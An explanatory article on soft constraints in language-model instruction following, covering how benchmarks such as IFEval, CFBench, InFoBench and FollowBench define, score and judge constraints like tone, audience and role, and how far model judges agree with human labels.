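# Soft constraints in language-model instruction following: what they are and how they are graded

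## What makes a constraint soft

People who ask a chatbot to write something usually also set a length, a tone or a reader, or name something the answer has to mention. Researchers who study language models call each separable requirement a constraint. Instruction following is the skill of meeting the constraints while still doing the task. A constraint is soft if checking it takes judgement about meaning or manner, unlike a word limit, which a few lines of code can check. To grade soft constraints in bulk, researchers mostly prompt a second language model, the judge, to decide whether a response satisfies a given constraint.

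An everyday request can mix hard and soft constraints: "In at most 80 words, explain why the moon changes shape. Use the word 'shadow', sound cheerful, write for a six-year-old, and answer as a lighthouse keeper." The task is to explain the phases of the moon, subject to five constraints: a word limit, a required word, a tone, an audience and a role.

A program can check the word count by splitting the response at the spaces, and it can check for the required word by searching for the string "shadow". The search doesn't check meaning, so a response that wrongly attributes the moon's phases to the earth's shadow, which causes lunar eclipses, still passes. Tone, reading level and voice can't be checked so simply. A sarcastic answer that keeps repeating "wonderful" would pass a search for cheerful words. A readability formula that counts syllables would treat "orbit" as easy because it has only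 two, even if the reader doesn't know the word. A response meant to sound like a lighthouse keeper can mention the lamp and the fog and otherwise read like an encyclopedia entry.

### Hard constraints and IFEval

*TinyJudge* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines a hard constraint as an objective requirement that a deterministic program can verify, such as output in JSON. It defines a soft constraint as a subjective quality that takes semantic understanding to evaluate, such as a professional tone. Most recent papers use essentially the same definitions. *Step-by-Step Mastery* (Ren, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) makes the same distinction and divides soft constraints into content, situation and style.

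The terms "hard" and "soft" have an older meaning that still causes confusion. *U-Define* (2026) explains that in planning and scheduling, a valid solution must meet every hard constraint, while a soft constraint is a preference, so a plan that breaks it is worse but still valid. In that sense, the lighthouse keeper could be a hard constraint if the user insists on him, and the 80 words could be a soft one if the user only wants something short. How much a constraint matters is a separate question from how it is checked, but papers sometimes conflate the two. For example, *Models Recall What They Violate* (2026), a study of how models keep to constraints over several turns of conversation, uses 234 "hard" constraints, but only 104 of them (44.4 percent) include a number that a program can test.

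Most program-checked testing descends from IFEval, a benchmark introduced by Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023) in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*. They found human grading slow and expensive, distrusted models as graders, and saw no clear standard for judging whether a response follows an instruction like "write with a funny tone". So they used only "verifiable instructions", which a simple deterministic program can check. The 25 types of instruction cover things like including certain keywords, using a letter a set number of times, writing a minimum number of sentences, avoiding commas, and answering in capitals. They wrote 541 prompts, each with one to three such instructions.

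Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that very few instructions are fully verifiable. Their example is an email that must end with "P.S. I do like the cake". If a model puts the sentence in bold, it adds asterisks to the text, and the response fails a plain string comparison. They therefore compute two scores. For the strict score, they check the response as it stands. For the loose score, they check the original and seven variants, made by removing the bold markers, the first line, the last line or any combination of these, and the response passes if any version does. The loose check accepts the bold sentence, but it also accepts a response that exceeds its word limit if removing the first line brings it within the limit. GPT-4 followed every instruction in 76.89 percent of the prompts on the strict score and 79.30 percent on the loose score.

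Later models have left little of that room for improvement. Zeng and colleagues report 95.56 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. The larger complaint is that IFEval checks only part of what a prompt asks for. One sample prompt in the IFEval paper asks for a funny, memorable name for a new time zone and tells the model to repeat the request word for word before answering. A program checks the repetition but not whether the name is funny. In *LIFT*, Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026) object more generally that the constraints in the dominant benchmarks mostly concern words and formatting and are independent of the main task. Their benchmark, in which models draft documents from an outline, therefore combines "verifiable" constraints with "judged" ones, which cover what each section must say.

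### The CFBench category system

A benchmark that goes beyond counting needs an inventory of what people ask for. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) built one for *CFBench* from 800,000 queries that users had typed into language-model websites over six months and more than 300,000 items from standard language-processing tasks. They discarded very long and very short instructions and removed near-duplicates by clustering, which left about 30,000. GPT-4 then extracted about 5,000 different "atomic" constraints, the smallest units of requirement in an instruction. Three experts cut these to 1,000 and arranged them in 10 categories with 25 subcategories.

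Both the logs and the extraction prompt shaped the ten categories. The prompt told GPT-4 that common types include content, numerical, style and format constraints, so it named four of the categories in advance. The language of the data, Chinese, also influenced the definitions. The definition of syntactic constraints mentions the *ba*-construction, a Chinese sentence pattern that places the object before the verb.

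The ten categories are content, numerical, stylistic, format, linguistic, situation, example, inverse, contradictory and rule constraints. An inverse constraint excludes something, such as political topics. An example constraint asks the model to continue a pattern from a few samples, and a rule constraint sets up a logic of its own, such as arithmetic in which every sum comes out one too high. The types that bear most on tone, audience and role are these:

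| Type | Category in CFBench | What it demands | Example from CFBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical | Content | Particular words or symbols, sometimes in a particular place | Include the word "beautiful" |
| Tone and emotion | Stylistic | An emotional tone such as anger, joy or politeness | A letter in an angry and sarcastic tone |
| Form and style | Stylistic | The conventions of a kind of writing | A passage in an encyclopedic style |
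| Authorial style | Stylistic | Imitation of a particular author | A passage in the style of Shakespeare |
| Audience-specific | Stylistic | Text that suits a particular group of readers | A poem for a 6-year-old |
| Role-based | Situation | The traits, language and behaviour of a character | "You are Confucius, how do you decide?" |
| Contradictory | Contradictory | Requirements that exclude one another | A five-character quatrain of 1,000 words |

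Unlike the other types, the contradictory type describes a relation between constraints, each of which may be checkable on its own. For example, a program could count both the characters and the words of that quatrain.

Other papers categorize constraints differently. *EIFBENCH* (Zou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses four categories, places audience under situation, and lists tone under both content and style. *IF-RewardBench* (2026) merges several earlier systems into 7 categories and 54 subcategories. It matters little whether writing for a six-year-old counts as style or situation, unless someone compares "style" scores from two benchmarks as if they measured the same thing.

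CFBench does not label constraints as hard or soft. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o judge every constraint, including word counts, and their results are a reason not to read "hard" as "difficult". All the models they compared by subcategory did poorly on required words, word counts and sentence counts, and better on writing for an audience. Some of that may be due to the judge's trouble with counting. Newer models still score much lower on CFBench than on IFEval, and Zeng and colleagues report a CFBench score of 70 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. The gap does not measure softness, because a CFBench request has 4.24 constraints on average and counts as a success only if the response meets them all.

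### How the line moves

Two papers by a group at Fudan University reuse CFBench's list of constraints to generate practice requests for training, and add the hard and soft labels it lacked. The first, *LSRIF* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2026), defines soft constraints as those that fixed symbolic rules cannot reliably verify. Its hard table repeats IFEval's 25 types. Its soft table contains all but four of CFBench's 25 subcategories, leaving out lexical constraints, word counts, sentence counts and standard formats such as JSON. Those four are the obvious ones to check with a program, but the soft table still includes others that a program could check, such as paragraph counts ("divided into 3 sections") and a demand for output entirely in lowercase English. Both also appear in the hard table.

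*SEIF* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2026) describes soft constraints in its main text as ones that rule-based methods cannot verify. Yet its 25 soft types include the word "beautiful", a 50-word poem, three sentences, JSON and all-lowercase text. The same kinds of requirement appear in its separate list of 24 hard types, which includes required keywords, word counts, sentence counts, JSON and all-lowercase text.

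| Requirement | Label in *LSRIF* | Label in *SEIF* |
|---|---|---|
| A required word | Hard | Hard and soft |
| A word count | Hard | Hard and soft |
| JSON output | Hard | Hard and soft |
| A paragraph count | Hard and soft | Hard and soft |
| All lowercase | Hard and soft | Hard and soft |
| An angry and sarcastic tone | Soft | Soft |

The lists also lost information when they were copied. CFBench illustrates "complex context" with a counting puzzle about someone's place in a row of ten, whose answer is a number. In *LSRIF*, the puzzle has become "On the left, 10 total, what to do?", which can't be answered.

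The inconsistency appears across several papers. Zeng and colleagues define soft constraints as those that rules can't verify, yet their examples include a limit of 15 words per sentence, which a rule can check. *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving* (2026) classifies "structure" as soft, on the ground that a rule-based approach is infeasible. A prompt in *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026) tells a model to extract only hard constraints and includes structural ones, such as the number of paragraphs or sections.

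Part of the disagreement comes from wording. IFEval makes paragraphs countable by telling the model which divider to put between them. "Divided into 3 sections" prescribes no divider, so a program would have to guess whether a blank line, a heading or a number starts a new section. The same requirement can therefore be hard in one phrasing and soft in another, which partly justifies classifying paragraph counts as soft. That reasoning doesn't apply to "all lowercase", which a program can check by converting the response to lowercase and looking for a difference.

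The label can determine how a constraint is checked. In LSRIF, programs check the hard constraints during training, while a reward model, a smaller model trained to score responses, checks the soft ones. Against human labels, that reward model reached an F1 score of 0.86, where F1 accounts for both wrongly granted and wrongly withheld passes and 1 is perfect. A lowercase constraint therefore gets an exact check if its source table lists it as hard, and a fallible one if the table lists it as soft. On the hard constraints of CFBench, Zeng and colleagues found that a rule checker had a precision of 96 percent, meaning that human experts confirmed 96 percent of the passes it gave. The language model Qwen3-32B had a precision of 76.5 percent when it judged all the constraints of a request at once. The label also affects how results are read, since a reported improvement on "soft constraints"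 may partly reflect constraints that a program could check, such as paragraph counts.

### Three meanings of "soft"

Lists of soft constraints vary because the word "soft" covers three different properties: no simple program can check the constraint, it can be met to a greater or lesser degree, or reasonable readers can disagree about whether a response meets it. A cheerful tone has all three, so although it is a natural example, it is a poor guide to soft constraints that have only one or two.

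The first test of softness is whether a program can check the constraint. A program can check "all lowercase" but not "sound cheerful". A less obvious case in *TinyJudge* is a request to explain how to tidy up program code through the metaphor of pruning a bonsai, without naming any programming language. A list of forbidden words can't reliably enforce that ban, because Go, Swift and C are all programming languages, and a string search would fail a response for the sentence "Go slowly with the shears". Someone has to decide from context what the word means.

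One mention of Python breaks that ban completely, but a word limit can be missed by a little or a lot. Against a limit of 80, 81 words is a smaller miss than 300. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026) uses programs to grade formatting, lexical and syntactic constraints from 0.0 to 1.0, and a judge to grade semantic, business and legal ones from 1 to 10. Both kinds of constraint can therefore be met by degree. Researchers who need a yes or a no have to choose a cutoff, and their choices differ. The human annotators for *LSRIF* were told to count partial fulfilment as a failure. Those for *TinyJudge* rated soft constraints from 1 to 5, and a 4 was enough to pass. A mostly cheerful account of the moon could fail under the first rule and pass under the second.

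People who call a constraint subjective tend to mean that readers disagree about whether a response meets it. That disagreement is real, though smaller than one might expect. Zeng and colleagues had three experts label 100 cases with hard constraints and 100 with soft ones. Agreement was 0.89 for hard constraints and 0.72 for soft ones, measured with Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. Part of the gap may come from the scales, because the experts graded hard constraints pass or fail and soft ones on the five-point scale, which leaves more room to differ. However, all three were language-processing researchers with a shared rubric, which may have raised their agreement. Parents and primary-school teachers might well disagree more often over whether a poem suits a six-year-old.

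People can disagree about hard constraints too. IFEval's list includes answers of "around" a given number of words, and a program can check "around 400" only after someone has decided whether 450 is close enough. In the example with the cake in bold type, readers would probably all agree, and the strict program's result would differ from their judgment.

A constraint is soft if, once the wording of the request is fixed, checking it still requires judgement about meaning or manner. Degrees of compliance and disagreement between graders can't mark the boundary, because both occur with word counts as well as with tone. By this test, "all lowercase" is hard whichever table it appears in, and the ban on naming programming languages is soft, even though hardly anyone would disagree about whether a response complied.

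## How a soft constraint becomes a score

To score a response, researchers usually break the request into a checklist of yes/no questions, one for each requirement. They show a judge the request, the response and one question at a time, then combine the verdicts. The request about the moon would give five questions, from the word limit to the lighthouse keeper's voice. *Rubrics to Tokens* (2026) trains models on such verdicts ("rubric" is another word for a checklist). It uses programs to answer the questions about hard constraints and a judge to answer the rest.

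The same response can score higher or lower depending on how researchers word the checks, what they show the judge and how they add up the verdicts.

### Writing the checklist

*InFoBench* (Qin, Song and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 500 instructions and 2,250 yes/no questions, gave the method much of its present form. One expert wrote the questions for each instruction and a second reviewed them until both agreed that every question was clear and covered a single requirement. One instruction is to write ten one-sentence hotel reviews, five positive and five negative, each starting with "CUSTOMER" and a number, followed by a two-sentence summary. The first of its eight questions is whether the text includes hotel reviews at all, and the last is whether the summary captures the overall sentiment and key points. Nearly any response will pass the first question, so it raises every model's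 score without helping to distinguish between models.

Writing checklists by hand is slow, so later benchmarks have models draft them. For *XIFBench* (2025), a multilingual benchmark, GPT-4o extracted the questions, and two annotators reviewed those for a tenth of the instructions. Among other things, they checked whether each question matched an explicit part of the instruction and whether the questions covered every stated constraint. Zhang and colleagues also used models to draft CFBench's checklists, then had annotators correct them. Inspectors later rated 93 percent of a sample of 100 as high quality.

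*GIM* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that draw on several mental skills at once, has four design rules for a check: it should be clear, test exactly one aspect, be measurable, and not depend on other checks. The one-aspect rule is hard to apply to soft constraints, because a user who wants a "warm and reassuring" letter may have one tone in mind or two. A letter that is warm but not reassuring gets no credit if the checklist covers both words in one question, and half the credit if it has a question for each.

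### What the judge reads

*Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* (2026) uses a typical recent prompt. The judge receives the user's request, the response and a single criterion, and returns 1 if the response fully meets the criterion and 0 otherwise, with a one-line reason. Under the prompt's guidelines, the judge should ignore weaknesses outside the criterion, so a cheerful answer with factual errors about the moon still passes the check on tone. The judge should also take words like "every" and "at most" literally, pass a prohibition only if the forbidden element is entirely absent, and go by meaning rather than matching keywords.

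Much of this comes from the prompt that Qin and colleagues wrote for GPT-4. The judge could answer yes only if the text met the condition entirely, so "even minor inaccuracies" meant a no. For example, if every sentence had to use the second person, the judge had to answer no if one sentence didn't. It also had to answer no if the text lacked the information needed to answer the question, as when the question was about the second sentence of a one-sentence response. The prompt in *Rubrics to Tokens* repeats these rules almost word for word and adds that other requirements in the request should not affect the verdict.

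Prompts differ more in what else they give the judge. Qin and colleagues left out the instruction itself, because they assumed the questions already covered it, and included only accompanying text, such as a passage to summarize. They asked GPT-4 the questions one after another in a single conversation, so that its earlier answers stayed in the context. This worked better than asking everything at once or asking each question separately, although a mistaken answer can influence the next one. Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-4o the instruction, the response and the whole checklist together. In *SEQUOR* (2026), which tests models over long conversations, the judge decides on each constraint separately after every turn.

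Judges also differ in whether they give the reason before or after the verdict. A language model generates text in order, so a reason written after the verdict can't have influenced it, unless the model also reasoned before it began its answer. In *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty*, the verdict comes first. In *Bridging Auxiliary Constraints to Resolve Instruction Following in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), the judge works through its findings step by step and gives the score on the last line.

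The score also depends on the judge. When Qin and colleagues graded six models with two versions of GPT-4, the newer version scored every model 3.9 to 6.0 percentage points lower but ranked them in the same order. Comparing two models' scores is therefore unreliable if different judges graded the models, even with identical checklists.

### Why not a single score?

Researchers still use the older approach, in which the judge rates the whole response at once. In one prompt from *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026), the judge gives a single score from 1 to 10 that covers helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and how well the response follows the constraints. A lively answer that ignored the reader's age and a dull one that met every constraint could both score 7.

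Qin and colleagues tested whether checklists make graders agree more. Three experts first gave responses to 50 instructions an overall score from 1 to 5, then answered the checklist questions for the same responses. The researchers used each set of marks to determine which of two models had done better on each instruction, or whether they had tied. The experts' agreement on these outcomes, measured with Fleiss' kappa, was 0.284 with the overall scores and 0.532 with the checklists. The fixed order weakens the comparison somewhat, because the experts had already read each response before they used the checklist. Agreement rose more on the easier instructions (from 0.241 to 0.537) than on the harder ones (from 0.302 to 0.493), although Qin and colleagues describe the benefit as greatest on the harder ones.

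People take a long time to grade responses with checklists, which is the main reason for using a model as the judge. Qin and colleagues report that grading five responses to each of those 50 instructions took experts 24 hours of work and cost $1,416. GPT-4 took one hour and cost $19.40.

### Levels and dependencies

*FollowBench* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2023), which appeared a few months before InFoBench, adds constraints to a question one at a time. For example, the question of how the US states got their names becomes a level 1 request when "in the writing style of Shakespeare" is added. At level 2 the answer also needs a touch of humour, and so on up to five constraints. The judge sees the original question and every later version, identifies what each step added, and returns a list with a yes or no for each constraint.

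FollowBench has two main scores. The "hard satisfaction rate" is the share of requests in which the response meets every constraint. The "soft satisfaction rate" is the average share of constraints met. Here "hard" and "soft" describe how strictly the verdicts are combined. Both rates cover word limits as well as tone, so the soft satisfaction rate is not a score on soft constraints. The two rates are always equal at level 1, where each request has only one constraint. At level 5, GPT-4 had a soft rate of 72.3 percent and a hard rate of 61.9 percent on the same responses.

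A third score counts how many levels in a row a model passes, starting from the first. A model that passes levels 1, 2, 3 and 5 but fails level 4 gets a 3. GPT-4 averaged 3.3.

Jiang and colleagues tested their judge prompt on 100 cases, comparing its verdicts with the majority view of three experts on whether each response met all its constraints. The judge agreed with the experts in 88 percent of cases. When the prompt left out the earlier versions of the request, agreement fell to 79 percent. Agreement was 67 percent with a general prompt that rated quality from 0 to 10, where any score above 5 counted as a pass. This last result shows that a general quality rating is a poor substitute for checking compliance. It doesn't show that a judge needs a checklist, because the comparison didn't include a prompt asking for a single verdict on the constraints.

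Both benchmarks treat checks as independent, though they often aren't. Qin and colleagues describe a request for an eviction notice to a tenant named John Smith. The model restated the request, including the name, without writing a notice, but GPT-4 still answered yes when asked whether the eviction notice contained the name.

*Benchmarking Complex Instruction-Following with Multiple Constraints Composition*, by Wen, Ke and colleagues, introduces ComplexBench, a benchmark whose scoring accounts for dependencies between checks. It distinguishes constraints that apply together ("And"), tasks to complete in order ("Chain") and branches that depend on a condition ("Selection"). For example, one request asks the model to describe the Mona Lisa in under 100 words. If the painting contains an animal, the model should then describe the painting in detail in Chinese, focusing on the animals. Otherwise,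 it should give the year the painting was created, its background and its impact, in that order. The checklist for this request has ten checks, and a response gets credit for a check only if it also passes every check on which that one depends.

Suppose the judge answers no only to the fifth question, which asks whether the further description begins with the year. A plain count gives the response 9 out of 10. ComplexBench gives it 5 out of 10, because the four later checks on background and impact depend on the fifth and fail with it. A response that wrongly finds an animal loses all six checks on the year, background and impact, which seems right because it has followed the wrong branch. But the rule seems harsh on a response whose only fault is where it puts the year. *LSRIF* uses a milder version for its rewards, in which each earlier failure halves the credit for later steps.

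The Mona Lisa checklist also contains four questions about factual accuracy, such as whether the model gives the year as 1503, although the request never mentions accuracy. Most users would want accuracy, but these questions would break XIFBench's rule that every check must match an explicit statement. *TOWER* (2024) keeps InFoBench's questions but arranges them in a tree and weights them by position instead of equally.

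### CSR, ISR and PSR

CFBench reports three scores from the same verdicts. There are m requests, and request i has nᵢ constraints. Let sᵢⱼ be 1 if the response to request i meets constraint j, and 0 if it doesn't.

The constraint satisfaction rate (CSR) is the share of constraints met in each request, averaged over the requests:

CSR = (1/m) Σᵢ (1/nᵢ) Σⱼ sᵢⱼ

The instruction satisfaction rate (ISR) is the share of requests in which the response meets every constraint. With sᵢ equal to 1 for such a request and 0 for any other:

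ISR = (1/m) Σᵢ sᵢ

The priority satisfaction rate (PSR) takes into account that some constraints matter more. Each request in CFBench has primary and secondary constraints. If the response misses any primary constraint, the request scores 0. If it meets them all, the score depends on A, the share of secondary constraints met:

PSRᵢ = 1 if 0.5 + 0.5A > 0.8, and 0 otherwise

PSR = (1/m) Σᵢ PSRᵢ

CSR and ISR correspond to FollowBench's soft and hard satisfaction rates. InFoBench's score, the "decomposed requirements following ratio", is similar to CSR but pools the checks from all requests before dividing, which gives requests with longer checklists more weight. Suppose a model meets both constraints of one request and four of eight in another. The pooled score is 6 out of 10, or 0.6, while CSR is the average of 1 and 0.5, or 0.75.

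To see how the three scores differ, suppose the lighthouse keeper's explanation is for a small card in a children's museum. The word limit and the six-year-old reader are primary constraints, while the word "shadow", the cheerful tone and the lighthouse keeper's voice are secondary.

| What the response misses | Primary met | Secondary met | CSR | ISR | PSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The voice | 2 of 2 | 2 of 3 | 0.8 | 0 | 1 |
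| The voice and the cheerful tone | 2 of 2 | 1 of 3 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| The word limit | 1 of 2 | 3 of 3 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |

In the first row, A is 2/3, so 0.5 + 0.5A is about 0.83, just above the threshold. In the second, A is 1/3 and the sum is about 0.67. The third response has the same CSR as the first, but it doesn't fit on the card.

CSR doesn't show which constraints a model misses, or whether its failures are spread across requests or concentrated in a few. If every request has five constraints, a model that misses one in each has a CSR of 0.8 and an ISR of 0. A model that meets every constraint in four requests out of five and none in the fifth also has a CSR of 0.8, but its ISR is 0.8. *Rubrics to Tokens* raises a related objection to CSR as a training signal, that two very different responses can get the same score by meeting different constraints.

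A response that fails one constraint out of five gets the same ISR score as one that fails all five. ISR also tends to fall as requests include more constraints, even if the model is no worse at any single constraint. If a model meets each constraint 90 percent of the time and its failures are independent, it will meet all of them in 59 percent of requests with five constraints and 35 percent of requests with ten.

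PSR depends on a judgement, not visible in the score, about which constraints matter most. The people who built CFBench decided which were primary, and a different user might rank them differently. Zhang and colleagues chose the threshold of 0.8 based on users' feedback about how satisfied they were with responses. To pass it, A must be greater than 0.6. With three secondary constraints, a response may miss one. With one or two, it may miss none, so PSR is the same as ISR. With five it may still miss only one, because meeting three of the five gives exactly 0.8 and the score must be higher. CFBench requests average only about four constraints, 1.84 of them primary, so many probably leave little or no room for the tolerance that PSR was meant to add.

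The choice of score can make the same model look strong or weak. On the harder half of CFBench, GPT-4o had a CSR of 0.816, a PSR of 0.582 and an ISR of 0.438. Papers also put different kinds of score next to each other. In its main results, *LSRIF* reports GPT-4o at 65.3 on CFBench and 58.5 on AgentIF, a benchmark of long instructions from real applications. The CFBench figure is an ISR, the share of requests with every constraint met, while the AgentIF figure is the share of constraints met. AgentIF's instructions have 11.9 constraints on average, so the gap would be much wider if both figures were ISRs.

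### Partial fulfilment

All three formulas need a 1 or a 0 for each constraint, but a response can be somewhat cheerful. The annotators for *LSRIF* counted partial fulfilment as failure, but their instructions were still more lenient than those for InFoBench's judge. A response could be imperfect if it clearly fulfilled the requirement, and the annotators were to judge tone, style or level of detail by the whole response instead of a single word or phrase. A cheerful explanation with one flat sentence would pass under those instructions, but a strict judge could fail it under InFoBench's rule about minor inaccuracies.

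That difference matters more for soft constraints than for hard ones. If a user sets a rule for every sentence, it is reasonable to fail a text in which one sentence out of ten breaks it. But a user who asks for a cheerful tone hasn't asked for every sentence to be cheerful, and a text written that way might well be tiresome to read.

Other schemes give credit for partial success. *GIM* allows partial credit on individual checks. In one of the grading formats compared in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), the judge rates each criterion from 0 to 10, where 10 is full satisfaction and 1 to 9 is partial. For a score below 10, the judge must also identify the important requirements that are missing or only partly met. *Bridging Auxiliary Constraints* first labels each constraint as binary or continuous. Binary constraints, such as exact formatting, get 0 or 1, while continuous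 ones, such as the level of detail, can get any value in between.

Suppose a response fully meets four of the five constraints on the museum card and scores 7 out of 10 on the fifth, cheerfulness. With partial credit, its average is 0.94. Its CSR is 0.8 if partial fulfilment counts as failure, or 1 if a 7 counts as a pass. Partial credit keeps information that a yes-or-no grade loses, but it requires the judge to tell a 6 from a 7, and most requests give the judge no basis for doing so.

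### Agreement with experts

Zhang and colleagues checked whether PSR matches human judgments of a response. Three experts scored the responses of Qwen2-7B-Instruct, a small open model, to 100 CFBench requests. The researchers then used a kappa coefficient to measure how well different automatic scores agreed with the experts.

| Automatic score | Kappa with experts |
|---|---|
| PSR, with GPT-4o as judge | 0.77 |
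| PSR, with Qwen2-72B as judge | 0.72 |
| One direct overall score from GPT-4o | 0.60 |

Qwen2-72B with a checklist agreed with the experts more than GPT-4o did without one, so the checklist helped more than using a stronger judge. This fits the results from InFoBench and FollowBench, although in all three cases the researchers were testing their own method, on 50 or 100 items.

The sample also came from a single, relatively weak model, Qwen2-7B-Instruct, which had a PSR of 0.502 across the whole benchmark, compared with 0.735 for GPT-4o. A weaker model probably produces more failures that are easy to spot, such as a missing section or the wrong format. A judge that catches those may do less well on responses from a stronger model whose only fault is a slightly wrong tone.

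A judge can also get individual checks wrong and still agree on PSR. A response that meets both primary constraints and two of the three secondary ones has a PSR of 1. If the judge wrongly passes the third secondary constraint, the PSR is still 1, so the mistake doesn't affect the kappa.

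## How far the judges can be trusted

Researchers test a judge by giving it checks whose answers they already trust and counting how often it agrees with those answers. Each test item consists of a request, a response, one check and the trusted answer, called the reference label. For example, an item might contain the request about the moon, a model's explanation, the question "Is the tone cheerful?" and the label "no".

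Most responses meet most of their constraints, so plain accuracy can mislead. If 85 of 100 checks have the label "yes", a judge that always answers yes is 85 percent accurate without catching a single failure. Researchers therefore often report balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on satisfied checks and on unsatisfied ones. This judge gets 100 percent on the satisfied checks and 0 on the unsatisfied ones, so its balanced accuracy is 50 percent, no better than guessing.

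The reference label for a word limit comes from a count, but the label for a cheerful tone comes from people, who may read carelessly, apply a stricter standard than their colleagues, or find different things cheerful. In *IF-RewardBench*, two annotators judged each response independently. They agreed on 92 percent of verdicts, with a kappa (chance-corrected agreement) of 0.67. A third person then re-examined the disputed cases, and the group discussed them until they agreed. The final label is a yes or no that doesn't record whether the annotators first disagreed.

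Labels also depend on how annotators use the options they have. In *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), annotators compared pairs of responses in seven languages and said which was more natural. They called it a tie in 2.5 percent of the Hindi comparisons and 95.1 percent of the French ones. The two groups probably had different ideas of when to call a tie, since the paired responses can hardly have differed so much more in naturalness in Hindi than in French. A judge that behaved the same way in both languages would therefore agree poorly with the labels in at least one of them.

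### Checks that judges dispute

*RUBRICEVAL* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on single checks from six instruction-following benchmarks, including InFoBench, ComplexBench and CFBench. Nine open models wrote the responses, so the failures in the test are ones that models actually make. Labelling thousands of checks by hand would have been slow, so other models produced the labels in three steps.

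Pan and colleagues first had four judges (Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1) each go through a response's whole checklist at once, and dropped every check on which all four agreed. The four then judged each remaining check separately and gave reasons. If they now agreed, the check went into the easy set, with their shared verdict as its label. If they still disagreed, two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, read the four judges' reasons and gave their own verdicts. Checks on which these two agreed went into the hard set, and the rest were dropped. This left 3,486 of the original 20,685 checks, with 2,034 in the easy set and 1,452 in the hard set.

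Two annotators labelled a random sample of 160 of these checks and settled their differences by discussion. Their verdicts matched the models' labels in 85.0 percent of cases, with a kappa of 0.70.

| Judge | Balanced accuracy, easy set | Balanced accuracy, hard set |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | not tested | 55.7 |
| GPT-4o | 84.4 | 56.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | not tested | 63.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 89.9 | 63.9 |
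| GPT-5.1 | not tested | 72.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | not tested | 73.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 89.6 | 75.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | not tested | 83.0 |
| o3 | not tested | 84.8 |

GPT-4o, which graded CFBench, does little better than guessing on the hard set. This doesn't mean its CFBench verdicts are close to random, because the hard set is only about 7 percent of the original pool and consists of checks that strong judges disagreed about twice. Even the easy set consists of checks that judges disagreed about in the first round.

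The way Pan and colleagues built the hard set also put some judges at a disadvantage. They selected checks on which four judges disagreed, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4.1 were two of those four. When judges split on a yes/no question, at least one must be wrong, so the four could not have averaged more than 75 percent accuracy on these checks in the selection round. This limit did not apply to GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, which were not among the four.

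The model o3 had an advantage because every label in the hard set is a verdict it had given after reading the other judges' reasons. When it judged the same checks without those reasons, it contradicted its earlier verdict roughly 15 percent of the time. DeepSeek-R1 had also approved every label, but it scored only 73.6. Reading other judges' reasons evidently changed many verdicts and probably improved them. On a separate set of checks with human labels, o3 alone was right in 79.9 percent of disputed cases, and the two-model procedure was right in 85.4 percent.

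Scores near the top of the table are hard to interpret. If people accept only about 85 percent of the labels, a judge that always agreed with people would score about 85. A higher score could mean that a judge shares the labelling models' mistakes. The test also can't detect errors that all four of the original judges made, because those checks were excluded at the start. Such errors seem uncommon, since the four were right in 96.6 percent of the cases where they agreed on the human-labelled set.

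### Is tone harder to judge?

Pan and colleagues sorted their checks into content, form, quality and style, and reported how accurate four judges were on each category. "Form" includes length limits, format and order. "Style" includes tone, grammar, roles and coherence over several turns.

| Kind of check | Qwen3-235B | gpt-oss-120b | GPT-4o | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content | 76.9 | 86.1 | 72.2 | 81.0 |
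| Form | 77.6 | 87.5 | 67.0 | 87.3 |
| Style | 79.2 | 86.6 | 74.7 | 78.5 |
| Style: writing style and tone only | 79.4 | 87.0 | 79.0 | 79.0 |

Tone doesn't stand out as hard to judge here. GPT-4o was 12 points more accurate on tone than on form, and only o3-mini did clearly worse on tone. In *IF-RewardBench*, by contrast, the judges did better on numerical and format constraints and struggled with style and situation, where they fell furthest short of people.

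The labels probably explain much of the difference. People wrote the labels in IF-RewardBench, while models wrote those in RubricEval. If models tend to call the same responses "friendly", a judge can score well against other models' labels even where readers would disagree with all of them. RubricEval also contains only disputed checks, so its figures don't show how often each kind of check causes a dispute. Tone checks could cause more disputes than word-count checks even if judges are equally accurate on the disputed checks of both kinds.

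### One check at a time

CFBench gives its judge the whole checklist at once, which takes fewer calls than asking about each check separately. Pan and colleagues compared the two approaches on a sample from both of their sets, with and without asking the judge for reasons before its verdict.

| What the judge does | Qwen2.5-32B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole checklist, verdicts only | 61.0 | 63.4 |
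| Whole checklist, reasons first | 69.9 | 70.4 |
| One check, verdict only | 69.0 | 75.5 |
| One check, reasons first | 77.4 | 82.2 |

These balanced accuracies favour judging one check at a time with reasons, but the comparison is somewhat biased towards that procedure. The checks were chosen because judges had disagreed on them while reading whole checklists, and the easy labels came from judges who took one check at a time and gave reasons. GPT-4.1 was one of those judges, so its 95.7 percent on the easy checks under the same procedure is largely agreement with itself. Qwen2.5-32B had no part in the labelling and still improved. Even on the hard checks alone, reading one check at a time raised its score from 57.6 to 62.8 percent when it gave reasons. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* also found that judging several criteria in one call generally makes the verdicts worse.

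Mikhailov and colleagues got the opposite result on a different task, in which twelve judges compared two responses on broad criteria such as relevance and naturalness. Asking for reasons did not reliably bring the judges' ratings closer to people's, and when the judges had to give reasons, separating the criteria made all twelve worse. Giving reasons may help less on this task because a question like "Which is more natural?" doesn't point the judge to something specific in the response, as a yes/no check does.

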